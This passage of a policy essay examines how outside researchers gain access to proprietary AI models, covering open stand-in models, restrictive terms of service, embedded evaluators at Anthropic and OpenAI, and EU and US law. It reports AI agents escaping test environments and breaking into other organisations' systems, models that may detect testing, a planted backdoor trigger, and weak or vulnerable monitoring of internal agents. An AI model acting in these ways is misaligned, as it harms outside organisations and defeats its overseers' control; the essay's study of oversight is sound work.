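Open models also lag the best proprietary ones by "only several months", according to *TamperBench* (2026), a framework for testing whether safeguards survive tampering. When a new ability appears in a proprietary model, researchers may therefore soon be able to study something similar in an open one. It is hard to show that a researcher needs a particular company's model to study general questions about how language models work.

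The delay matters more when researchers are studying a new model that is already in use. Open models also differ from proprietary ones in their training data and safety training, so they are not equivalent even when they catch up in ability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently in tests from Anthropic's own earlier models. A researcher who had studied only another company's open model would have had little reason to expect Anthropic's result.

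*Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compromise in which any laboratory that releases a leading model must publish a small "analog" of it within one to three months. The analog would have between 0.5% and 5% of the original's parameters. The developer would train it on the same data, partly by teaching it to imitate the larger model, and would release the weights under an open licence. The paper estimates that an analog with eight billion parameters would cost about $93,000, or roughly 0.1% of the cost of training a leading model.

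The case for stand-ins depends on whether methods transfer from small models to large ones. In one experiment that Upadhyay and colleagues cite, researchers planted a hidden trigger in a model with half a billion parameters. They then stopped the model from responding to the trigger by using a steering vector, a pattern that changes a model's behaviour when added to its activations. Translated versions of the vector cut the response rate in two other models, with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, from nearly 100% to under 5%. Another team moved vectors from models with one or three billion parameters to a model with eight billion, where they had much the same effect as a vector made for that model.

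These results are encouraging, but the larger model was at most about eight times the size of the smaller one, whereas a proprietary model would be 20 to 200 times as large as its stand-in. Upadhyay and colleagues also cite evidence that models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters represent words in similar ways, which makes transfer across larger differences in size plausible but does not demonstrate it. They work at an AI company, Martian, and one of them, Narmeen Oozeer, led the first of the transfer experiments.

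A more basic difficulty is that the experiments tested whether a method for changing behaviour carries over to a larger model, not whether a small copy inherits its original's faults. If a large model can detect that it is being tested and its small copy cannot, the copy may pass or fail for different reasons. Finding no faults in the copy would then be weak evidence that the product people use has none.

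Researchers who use stand-ins also still need the developer's cooperation. Moving a steering vector from one model to another requires working out how the two models' internal numbers correspond, which takes access to the inside of both. Outside researchers could develop a method on the public stand-in and send it to the developer to run on the full model, but they would have to trust the developer's report of the results unless they also had remote white-box access to check it.

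## Surveys and case reports of access by permission

Even researchers who develop their methods on open models need a developer's cooperation to check a proprietary one, and some developers now offer it. If they offer enough, a law compelling access would be unnecessary. A similar question arises in copyright law about licences. The US Copyright Office considered whether suitable mining licences existed, and in the Darmstadt case a publisher's offer of a licence was not enough to displace the library's exception. It therefore matters whether the permission suits the research, as well as whether it exists.

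During 2026, AI developers gave a few chosen organisations much more generous permission, but other researchers still work under the same terms of service as any customer.

### The terms for ordinary customers

Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the rules that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI had published by November 2025. They listed every clause in Anthropic's terms, which were the most comprehensive, looked for equivalents in the others, and added any clauses that appeared only in the others. Anthropic's terms covered all 15 broad categories of restriction, OpenAI's 13, Google's 10, DeepSeek's 8 and xAI's 7. These counts reflect written terms and may not match how strictly each company treats researchers.

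All five companies prohibited "platform abuse", which often included breaking through a model's guardrails or getting round a ban. Safety researchers break through guardrails when they red-team a model (attack it to find its weaknesses). Davidson and colleagues conclude that such work "would be prohibited despite its importance".

Other clauses affect neighbouring fields. OpenAI required its approval for national security uses, but the team found no direct way to ask for it. Anthropic banned systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Three companies restricted passing a chatbot off as a human, which psychologists sometimes do in experiments.

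Some of these readings are cautious. For example, Anthropic's clause on manipulative techniques concerns people who develop a product or support an existing service, so it may not cover a laboratory experiment. But a researcher has to guess how the company would interpret the clause, and the company can change the wording at any time.

The study covers documents, not enforcement. Davidson and colleagues describe no case of a company suspending a researcher or threatening to sue one, and they leave interviews with affected researchers to later work. The 2024 copyright proceeding also produced many reported fears but hardly any documented effects. There is good evidence that companies' terms forbid much adversarial testing, but little that companies punish researchers for it.

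Two proposals would make this tolerance more secure. Davidson and colleagues want companies to add a standard "Research Use" section to their terms, modelled on academic licences for software and datasets, that would permit genuine research under ethical oversight. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call for safe harbours, which would shield people from liability if they act in good faith and follow established best practices.

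In Hohfeld's terms, both proposals would mainly give researchers a liberty. A researcher could attack a chatbot without fear of being sued, or perhaps of losing her account, but the company would not have to give her access to the model's activations or to an unreleased version.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw a model only in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do serious damage while its developer is still using it internally, and much of the risk depends on how well the company monitors it. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, gives the example of an attack by OpenAI's systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose long before there was a final version to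 test. Apollo was seeking work as an embedded evaluator at the time, but its point about timing is sound.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators "employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the access had begun for METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, so it would let evaluators see the information and publish their reasoned conclusions.

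Six METR employees received company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to remove certain sensitive details.

METR published its first large report from inside Anthropic on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how the work was done. Over eleven weeks, METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They took no payment but used Anthropic's models free of charge. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified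 tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration. A researcher with a customer account could not have seen most of the data behind that estimate.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the public version. Anthropic said its aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's judgement of it.

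A committee of the British House of Commons wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask about the basis for the redactions. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). She accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

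Anthropic also influenced what METR investigated. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, midway through the project and before METR had reached any conclusion. This division is one of the few measures that would show how seriously a company takes safety compared with speed, and outsiders cannot verify it without such a check.

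### What readers of the public versions missed

Two of METR's reviews show how a company's public account of risk can differ from its internal one. Both concern a report that Anthropic issued in August 2026 in two versions, one public and the other private and fuller.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by acting against human intentions. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples found only in the report's private version led them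 to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The other difference was in how much Anthropic said AI had sped up its research. In the public version, it wrote that the speedup was considerable but less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

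In both cases, the public version was more reassuring than the private one. This is strong evidence in favour of outside access. It also supports voluntary access, since Anthropic supplied the private report and let METR publish the criticism.

Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the October review, yet it made no redactions. In November it removed most of the key evidence. The formal terms do not explain this difference, but the subject probably does, because details of how a laboratory speeds up its research are useful to competitors, whereas an assessment of weak monitoring is mainly embarrassing. The October review was also lightweight, based on the private report alone.

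### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. On 16 November the company announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Goodfire works on interpretability, and Transluce is a non-profit laboratory that studies how AI models behave. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* details the terms of its own agreement.

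| Assessor | Subject | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring systems | OpenAI may ask for redactions, and must confirm most information from staff conversations before Apollo publishes it |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Interpretability researchers working inside the company | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |
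| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model saved during training, and records of the run | METR sets its own priorities, but only within the selected run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks with a handful of models, their unedited reasoning and selected tests | No published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

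Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the individual staff members and decides whether to grant requests for more access. But the agreement lets Transluce publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings.

The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious limit, because Apollo's case for embedded evaluators depends largely on what such models might do before release. Transluce will study at least one of these models, and the board committee will learn of any alarming findings, but the public may not.

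Apollo's rule about conversations is easier to defend. Apollo may not publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This prevents a careless remark from becoming an official finding, but it also lets OpenAI withhold confirmation of inconvenient information. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as essential to the agreement. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

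*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026) reports critics' view that the arrangement falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. She thought interviews mattered because employees can point out what outsiders are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce expects a fuller assessment in early 2027, though the two sides have not settled the details.

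### Levels of assurance

It is hard to judge whether such access is adequate without saying how much certainty it should provide. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, for audits of the most capable systems and the companies that build them:

- **AAL-1** corresponds to the best practice of January 2026. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly speak about a particular system. The paper recommends this level as a starting point for all developers of leading models.
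- **AAL-2** requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's own statements, and an assessment of risks across the whole organisation. The paper urges the leading companies to reach it soon.
- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** take progressively less on trust. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them in any way that mattered. Neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet.

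The access described in the paper includes model internals, training processes, records of how a company allocates computing power, governance documents and interviews with staff. Auditors would get more of these as the level rises and the scope of the audit widens. A few members of the team might read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI system might summarise it for them.

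By this standard, METR's work at Anthropic moved some way towards AAL-2, since it covered internal data, interviews and a question about the whole company. The abandoned check on computing power would have taken it further. Transluce's pilot looks closer to AAL-1, because it examines selected tests on selected models. Nobody has formally rated either arrangement, so these placements are approximate.

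The levels also limit what a law could reasonably demand. Nobody can yet rule out deception, so a statute could not reasonably require auditors to do so. Requiring companies to give AAL-2 access would be more reasonable, since Anthropic has already partly provided it. The paper's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, who know the practical difficulties but work for organisations that would carry out the audits.

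### The case that permission is enough

Voluntary access has grown quickly. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. By November, two of the four had evaluators working inside the company. No law required this access, and a statute drafted in 2024 might well have required less.

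Bot Mutiny notes that the research groups METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its internal AI agents and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working systems, though METR has not verified this.

Preparing records for an outside organisation led Anthropic to find an incident it had missed. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, the company disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' real systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff assembling transcripts for METR in August came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. A much wider search then found no others as serious. Compelled access would presumably have had the same effect, since staff would still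 have had to prepare the records.

Supporters of the voluntary approach can also point out that cooperation is hard to require by law. An evaluator inside a company benefits from employees who explain what the data mean and suggest where to look. A company that gave access only because a court ordered it to might supply nothing beyond what the order listed.

### Who chooses the researchers

The main weakness of access by permission is that the company under study chooses who studies it, and on what terms. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it examines, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges observes that an accountant with comparable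 ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

METR's published criticism of Anthropic is evidence that METR is not merely compliant. But its independence depends on both sides continuing to behave well. Bot Mutiny reports that METR has acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. A bank supervisor does not have that worry, because the bank cannot end her access.

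Payment creates a similar dependence. METR and Transluce refuse payment for this work, but Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. At OpenAI, Goodfire will report mainly to the company's own researchers, which Mowshowitz likens to contract work.

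Most of these arrangements are also closer to auditing than to research. An auditor checks a company's claims within a scope the company accepted. A researcher using a copyright exception chooses her own question, and the publisher of a medical journal has no say in which diseases she looks for. An uninvited university group that wanted to study how Claude or GPT-6 represents deception would still have only a customer account, under terms that may forbid the work.

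Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of verifying and auditing is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. When experts disagree about what the evidence means, letting many researchers debate it is better than relying on one trusted organisation's reading, and this matters more in a young science than in accounting.

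A law would not automatically solve that problem, because legislators would probably let companies keep some information confidential, and researchers given access under it might have to sign agreements much like METR's. But a regulator or court could decide whether a redaction was justified, whereas now the company decides. The same body could have ruled on whether Anthropic was entitled to drop the check on its computing power.

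Existing access programmes could be judged by the test copyright applies to licences, which is whether they meet researchers' needs. The programmes now partly meet the needs of researchers auditing Anthropic's models, which weakens the case for a law meant only to let a few expert evaluators examine those models. They still do not meet the needs of researchers whom no developer has chosen.

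## How laws that already compel access have worked

Several laws already require companies to give access to outsiders they did not choose, but none of those described here clearly lets an independent researcher study the internals of an AI model. The closest is Article 40 of the EU's 2022 Digital Services Act (DSA), which gives researchers a way to obtain data from the largest online platforms and search engines.

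| Law | Who may demand access | To what | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 40(4) | Vetted researchers, through a regulator | Non-public data about a very large platform or search engine | The regulator in the country where the company has its EU base |
| DSA, Article 40(12) | Researchers, with or without a university | Data that anyone can see on the service | The company first, with the European Commission enforcing |
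| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | The European Commission | Documents about general-purpose AI models, and the models themselves | The Commission |
| California's SB 53 | No outside researcher | Safety documents that developers must publish | The developer, within the statute's limits |
| EU rules on clinical trials | Anyone | Reports that drug companies filed to get a medicine approved | The European Medicines Agency |

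### Who may use Article 40

Before the DSA, researchers could get this kind of data only through platforms' voluntary programmes, which limited what they could study, according to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) from Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's media regulator. The programmes also shrank. Goanta and Iamnitchi, in *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026), recall that X began charging high fees for its data feed, Meta closed its research tool CrowdTangle, and TikTok offered researchers an incomplete and faulty interface. AI developers' voluntary arrangements with outside assessors could shrink in the same way.

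The DSA's strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. There are 28 such services, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. Their owners must assess the "systemic risks" the services create. These include illegal content, harm to human rights and elections, and threats to public security, public health and children (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

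Article 40(4) lets vetted researchers obtain non-public data to study these risks, or to judge whether a company's measures against them work. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces the conditions. A researcher must show that she:

- belongs to a research organisation, as the EU's 2019 copyright directive defines it;
- is independent of commercial interests;
- has disclosed who funds the work;
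- can keep the data secure and confidential;
- needs the data, for the period she asks for, and is not asking for a disproportionate amount;
- will use the data only for research on systemic risks;
- will publish her results free of charge.

The first condition comes directly from copyright law. The same definition determines which universities may mine journal articles under Article 3 of the copyright directive and who may request TikTok's internal data. The purpose, necessity and safeguards tests also have close counterparts in the list. The lawful-access condition has none, because a regulator's order takes its place.

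European lawmakers have already used conditions from copyright exceptions in a law that compels access, the Digital Services Act (DSA). They justified the duty to give access by the risks that very large services pose to the public, rather than by the reasons behind copyright exceptions. This suggests that copyright is more useful for deciding who should get access, and on what terms, than for explaining why a company should have to give it.

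### From application to order

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure. A researcher applies to the regulator in the country where the company has its EU base, either directly or through the regulator in her own country, which gives an initial opinion. The company's regulator always makes the final decision, normally within 80 working days. If it approves the application, it sends the company a binding order, called a "reasoned request", that sets the dates and means of access.

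Outsiders rarely know what data a company holds, so each company must publish a catalogue of it. Researchers may also ask for data the catalogue leaves out. The regulation's examples of what they might want include the posts that individual users saw, the data behind personalised recommendations, the results of tests on new features, and records of how moderation systems work. Bruns (2026) reports in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search Engine* that Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, in a September keynote, described the catalogues so far as underdeveloped and highly superficial.

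The regulator can let the company send the data out, or it can require everyone to work in a secure processing environment that the data do not leave. Whoever runs that environment must give each researcher an individual login, keep records of access, and supply enough computing power for the project. The company may not restrict standard analytical tools or add its own deletion rules unless the order allows it. This design resembles remote white-box access, and a public authority sets the terms. Under the voluntary agreements of 2026, by contrast, OpenAI decides whether to give an assessor more than it first agreed to.

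### Trade secret and security objections

A company has 15 days after receiving an order to ask for changes, on the ground that it does not have the data or that access would create "significant vulnerabilities" in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. The company must then propose another means of access or other data that would serve the purpose of the order.

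The regulator then has 15 days to decide. On the second ground, it considers whether the company has substantiated the vulnerability, how likely and severe the harm would be, and how far the planned safeguards already reduce it. According to the regulation's preamble, commercial considerations are a reason to change the means of access, for instance by adding security requirements, but not an automatic reason to refuse it.

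A company that loses can go to court or ask for mediation at its own expense, though the regulator may decline to take part in mediation. *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a guide to the Irish process by the law firm Matheson, suggests that a company that thinks a researcher is entitled to no access may have to appeal under Ireland's Broadcasting Act as soon as it receives the order.

Disputes over secrecy under these rules are mostly about how a researcher gets access, more than whether she does. But the process can take nearly eight months before anyone sees any data, not counting extensions or litigation. If every step runs to its limit, the application takes 80 working days, the company's objection and the regulator's answer take another 30 days, and mediation can add 65 working days. That delay may be tolerable for a historian studying an election, but a leading AI developer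 may have replaced its model by then.

### Applications and results so far

Article 40(4) was due to take effect in February 2024, but researchers could not use it until the Commission's detailed rules came into force 20 months later, at the end of October 2025. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated systems, reports in *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* that it filed a request on the original start date about the use of chatbots before the European elections of June 2024. The procedure opened more than a year after those elections.

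Researchers' interest in data access under the DSA seemed high. Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA two year on and what’s next* reports that 103 researchers surveyed by the Irish regulator planned 602 requests in the first year. By 19 May 2026, almost seven months in, regulators across the EU had received 49 applications and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026).

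The gap between 602 and 49 probably has several causes. People plan more projects in surveys than they carry out, and some researchers needed only public data, which they can request directly from the company. Germany's Digital Services Coordinator (2026) reported in January that applicants had withdrawn six of its first nine applications for that reason. The paperwork must have discouraged others. Weller's list of requirements, as Bruns records it, includes a data management plan, an assessment of privacy risks, compliance with international security standards, and a separate application for every platform.

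Weller said that regulators had not approved any applications under Article 40(4) as of 16 September 2026. Earlier that month, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) wrote in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to study Google's AI summaries. AlgorithmWatch's account describes only a request, so Weller's statement is more likely to be right.

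That record makes Article 40(4) weak evidence on the main objections to compelled access. If no company has yet had to hand over non-public data under it, nobody has tested the secure environments or the procedure for protecting trade secrets, and the absence of leaks so far doesn't show that they work. The first year does show that a legal right can exist for a long time before it helps anybody.

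### One rejected application

Goanta and Iamnitchi have published an account of their failed attempt to get data from TikTok. Their team, two computer scientists and a legal scholar at two Dutch universities, wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams may have boosted candidates on the platform before Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that TikTok's interface did not reliably supply, and for non-public data such as reported content and TikTok's internal guidelines for enforcing its rules.

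The applicants submitted their request on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and received the Irish regulator's rejection on 19 February 2026. The regulator was not satisfied on five of the seven conditions: their proof of status as researchers, their independence from commercial interests, their security measures, their reasons for wanting that data over that period, and their plans for publishing results without exposing personal data.

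Two of the researchers had taken part in a pilot that discussed how Article 40 would work, and their security plans followed standards that had won them research grants. One of their failures was a formality. They could not prove they worked at their universities because their documents were not in an official language of the deciding authority. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* says the regulator assesses documents only in English or Irish.

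The two researchers conclude that an application is a legal procedure rather than a grant proposal, and that a university's lawyers, security staff and data protection officer need to be involved from the start. They think much of the burden is justified because the data are so sensitive. They also admit that they applied before the regulators had issued guidance, so some of their trouble came from the system being new.

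Other difficulties may last. Most of the largest services have their EU base in Ireland, so one national authority makes most of the final decisions. Smaller research groups may have no lawyers. A law on AI models could reduce the burden by requiring an institution's security to be approved only once, rather than for every project. It would still need a regulator with enough technical staff to judge an experiment on a model, which is probably harder than judging a request for a table of posts.

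### Public data and the fine on X

Under Article 40(12), in force since 2023, researchers apply directly to the company for data that is already visible on its service, and they do not need to belong to a research organisation. The company makes the first decision, so this route is a useful test of what happens when a law creates a duty to provide access but lets the company control who gets it.

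The DSA's requirement to give researchers access to data worked badly at X. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the DSA, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) examines the decision, which a committee of the US House of Representatives had published in partly redacted form. For the first five months after the requirement took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications and approved none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. X mentioned only three employees who worked on requests, all part-time.

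X rejected applicants because they lived outside the EU or had no institutional affiliation, although Article 40(12) requires neither EU residence nor an affiliation. It also read the purpose test very narrowly. A project on attempts to manipulate elections worldwide could fail because it was not exclusively about Europe, or because it examined what users did with X rather than how X was built. The Commission rejected both readings, saying that research need only contribute to understanding risks in the EU and that many disciplines and methods qualify.

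X sold equivalent access to anyone who paid at least $5,000 a month, so the data were hardly secret. The Commission held that charging eligible researchers for public data, at least without an alternative, unlawfully restricts their work. It also told X to stop using its terms of service to forbid eligible researchers from collecting public data automatically (scraping).

The instruction on scraping overrides contract terms, as rules in some copyright statutes do. The US Copyright Office had no power over companies' terms of use when it considered AI research, but under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) a regulator could order the company to rewrite its contract.

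X has rejected about three quarters of researchers' applications and TikTok has approved about three quarters, according to a tracker of self-reported requests described on Snurblog, where the media scholar Axel Bruns publishes conference notes. Approval does not guarantee useful data. In October 2025 the Commission announced preliminary findings that TikTok, and Meta's Facebook and Instagram, were breaching the same duty, because burdensome procedures and tools often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. A preliminary finding lets a company reply or offer changes. When the Commission listed its enforcement of the public-data duty in May 2026, the only completed steps it named were the fine on X and commitments from the shopping site AliExpress.

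Going to court for access has been slow. GFF, a German civil liberties organisation, and the research group Democracy Reporting International sued X for public data before a German general election. The court had not decided by the time the election passed, so the request became pointless and only the question of legal costs remained.

The fine came more than two years after the duty began, so the threat of enforcement did not make X comply promptly. X's conduct shows that a reluctant company can make a right of access useless through slow replies and narrow definitions, without openly refusing to comply, though it does not prove that every company would do so. A statute for AI models that let developers vet the researchers would invite the same tactics, and the developers would have more at stake.

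### ChatGPT under the DSA

Article 40 will soon apply to an AI company. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, after OpenAI reported 159.1 million users of its search function in the EU. The stricter duties begin in January 2027. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect researchers to be able to request data on how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites its sources. They think it is unsettled whether the designated service includes the ordinary chat function, which can answer without searching the web, but they see a good argument that OpenAI must assess that function's risks as a related system.

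A safety researcher could plausibly ask for records of harmful answers, results of OpenAI's tests of new features, or logs from the filters. Interpretability research is harder to fit into a law about data. Unless OpenAI has recorded a model's activations, it can answer that the data do not exist, which the Commission's rules recognise as a possible ground for changing a request. Fine-tuning is even further from a request for existing records because it produces something new.

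The weights exist, and a determined applicant might argue that they count as data. OpenAI would then have a strong case that handing them over would create a significant vulnerability, and the likely compromise would be to let the applicant analyse them on a secure system. The applicant would also have to tie the request to one of the DSA's systemic risks and explain why less intrusive data would not be enough. No regulator has yet ruled on such a request.

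The threshold is the more basic problem because it depends only on how many people use a service, regardless of what the model can do. A very capable model that a company uses only internally, or sells to a few businesses, falls outside Article 40.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers the models themselves, but the power to compel access belongs to the Commission. Under Article 91, the Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose AI model to supply its technical documentation and any further information needed to check compliance. A scientific panel of independent experts that advises the Commission can ask it to make such a request.

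Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a model when documents are not enough to establish compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from the scientific panel. The Commission can demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. In August 2026 it gained the power to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

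Article 78 requires everyone involved in applying the Act to keep the developer's trade secrets, source code, and other sensitive information confidential. Authorities may ask only for what is strictly necessary, must secure what they receive, and must delete it once they no longer need it.

These articles show that a legislature can compel access to a proprietary model while taking trade secrets into account, but they do little for independent research. An academic whom the Commission appoints works as its agent on its question, and Article 78 limits what she can publish. A researcher with her own hypothesis about how a model represents deception cannot apply for access. The DSA gives regulators a similar power to demand data and explanations of algorithms, but it also has a separate route for researchers, which these articles lack.

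The first prominent test of the Commission's new powers may be close. The Next Web reported that by mid-October 2026 the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. An investigation would not necessarily involve an evaluation under Article 92. The companies may also have a legal defence, because the Act exempts some research and testing before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers these incidents.

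#### Outside evaluators in the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is more promising for researchers, though it is not binding. It describes how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models for systemic risks. Exceptions apply, for instance, when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or when the company has looked for suitable evaluators and found none.

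Signatories also promise to give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to a model after its release, including its written reasoning and, where one exists, a version with the fewest safeguards. They must publish their criteria for choosing among applicants. They agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who test in good faith, disclose flaws responsibly and publish what they find.

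These terms address several complaints that researchers made in the American proceeding, such as the fear of losing their accounts. But the company still sets the criteria and picks the evaluators, whereas under Article 40(4) a regulator decides who gets access. The code also contains little about giving outsiders access to activations or fine-tuning. It doesn't create a claim-right in Hohfeld's sense, because no particular researcher can demand that a company keep its promise to her.

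### Disclosure and audits in the United States

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, is the template for American state law on advanced AI. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also report how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer can apparently satisfy that duty by reporting truthfully that outsiders did very little. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years.

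*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a jointly written report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the means to check those companies' claims. The aim is to gather evidence that later laws can build on. The report says that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, and that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

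SB 53 is a useful comparison mainly because it falls far short of compelling research access. Readers learn what a company says about its testing and can hold the company to those statements. But a duty to publish would not by itself have exposed the differences METR found between the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report.

Congress has considered a stronger duty in the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would require the largest AI companies to submit their models to independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, endorsed parts of the bill in September 2026, while it was before lawmakers. It was the first time the company had supported a federal requirement for outside assessment.

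OpenAI's support for parts of the bill weakens the claim that developers could not accept any compulsory inspection, although such support commits a company to very little. An audit's usefulness would depend heavily on who chooses the auditor, what the auditor may see and whether the auditor may publish. An audit is also limited to a fixed question, and constitutional objections to compelled disclosure could narrow it further. University researchers would benefit only if the law gave them access to the auditors' evidence or separate access to the models.

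### Clinical trial reports

The same argument has gone on longer in medicine. A company that wants to sell a drug in the EU must give the European Medicines Agency (EMA) detailed reports of its clinical trials, often thousands of pages long. For years outsiders mostly saw the short versions that companies and their academic partners published in journals.

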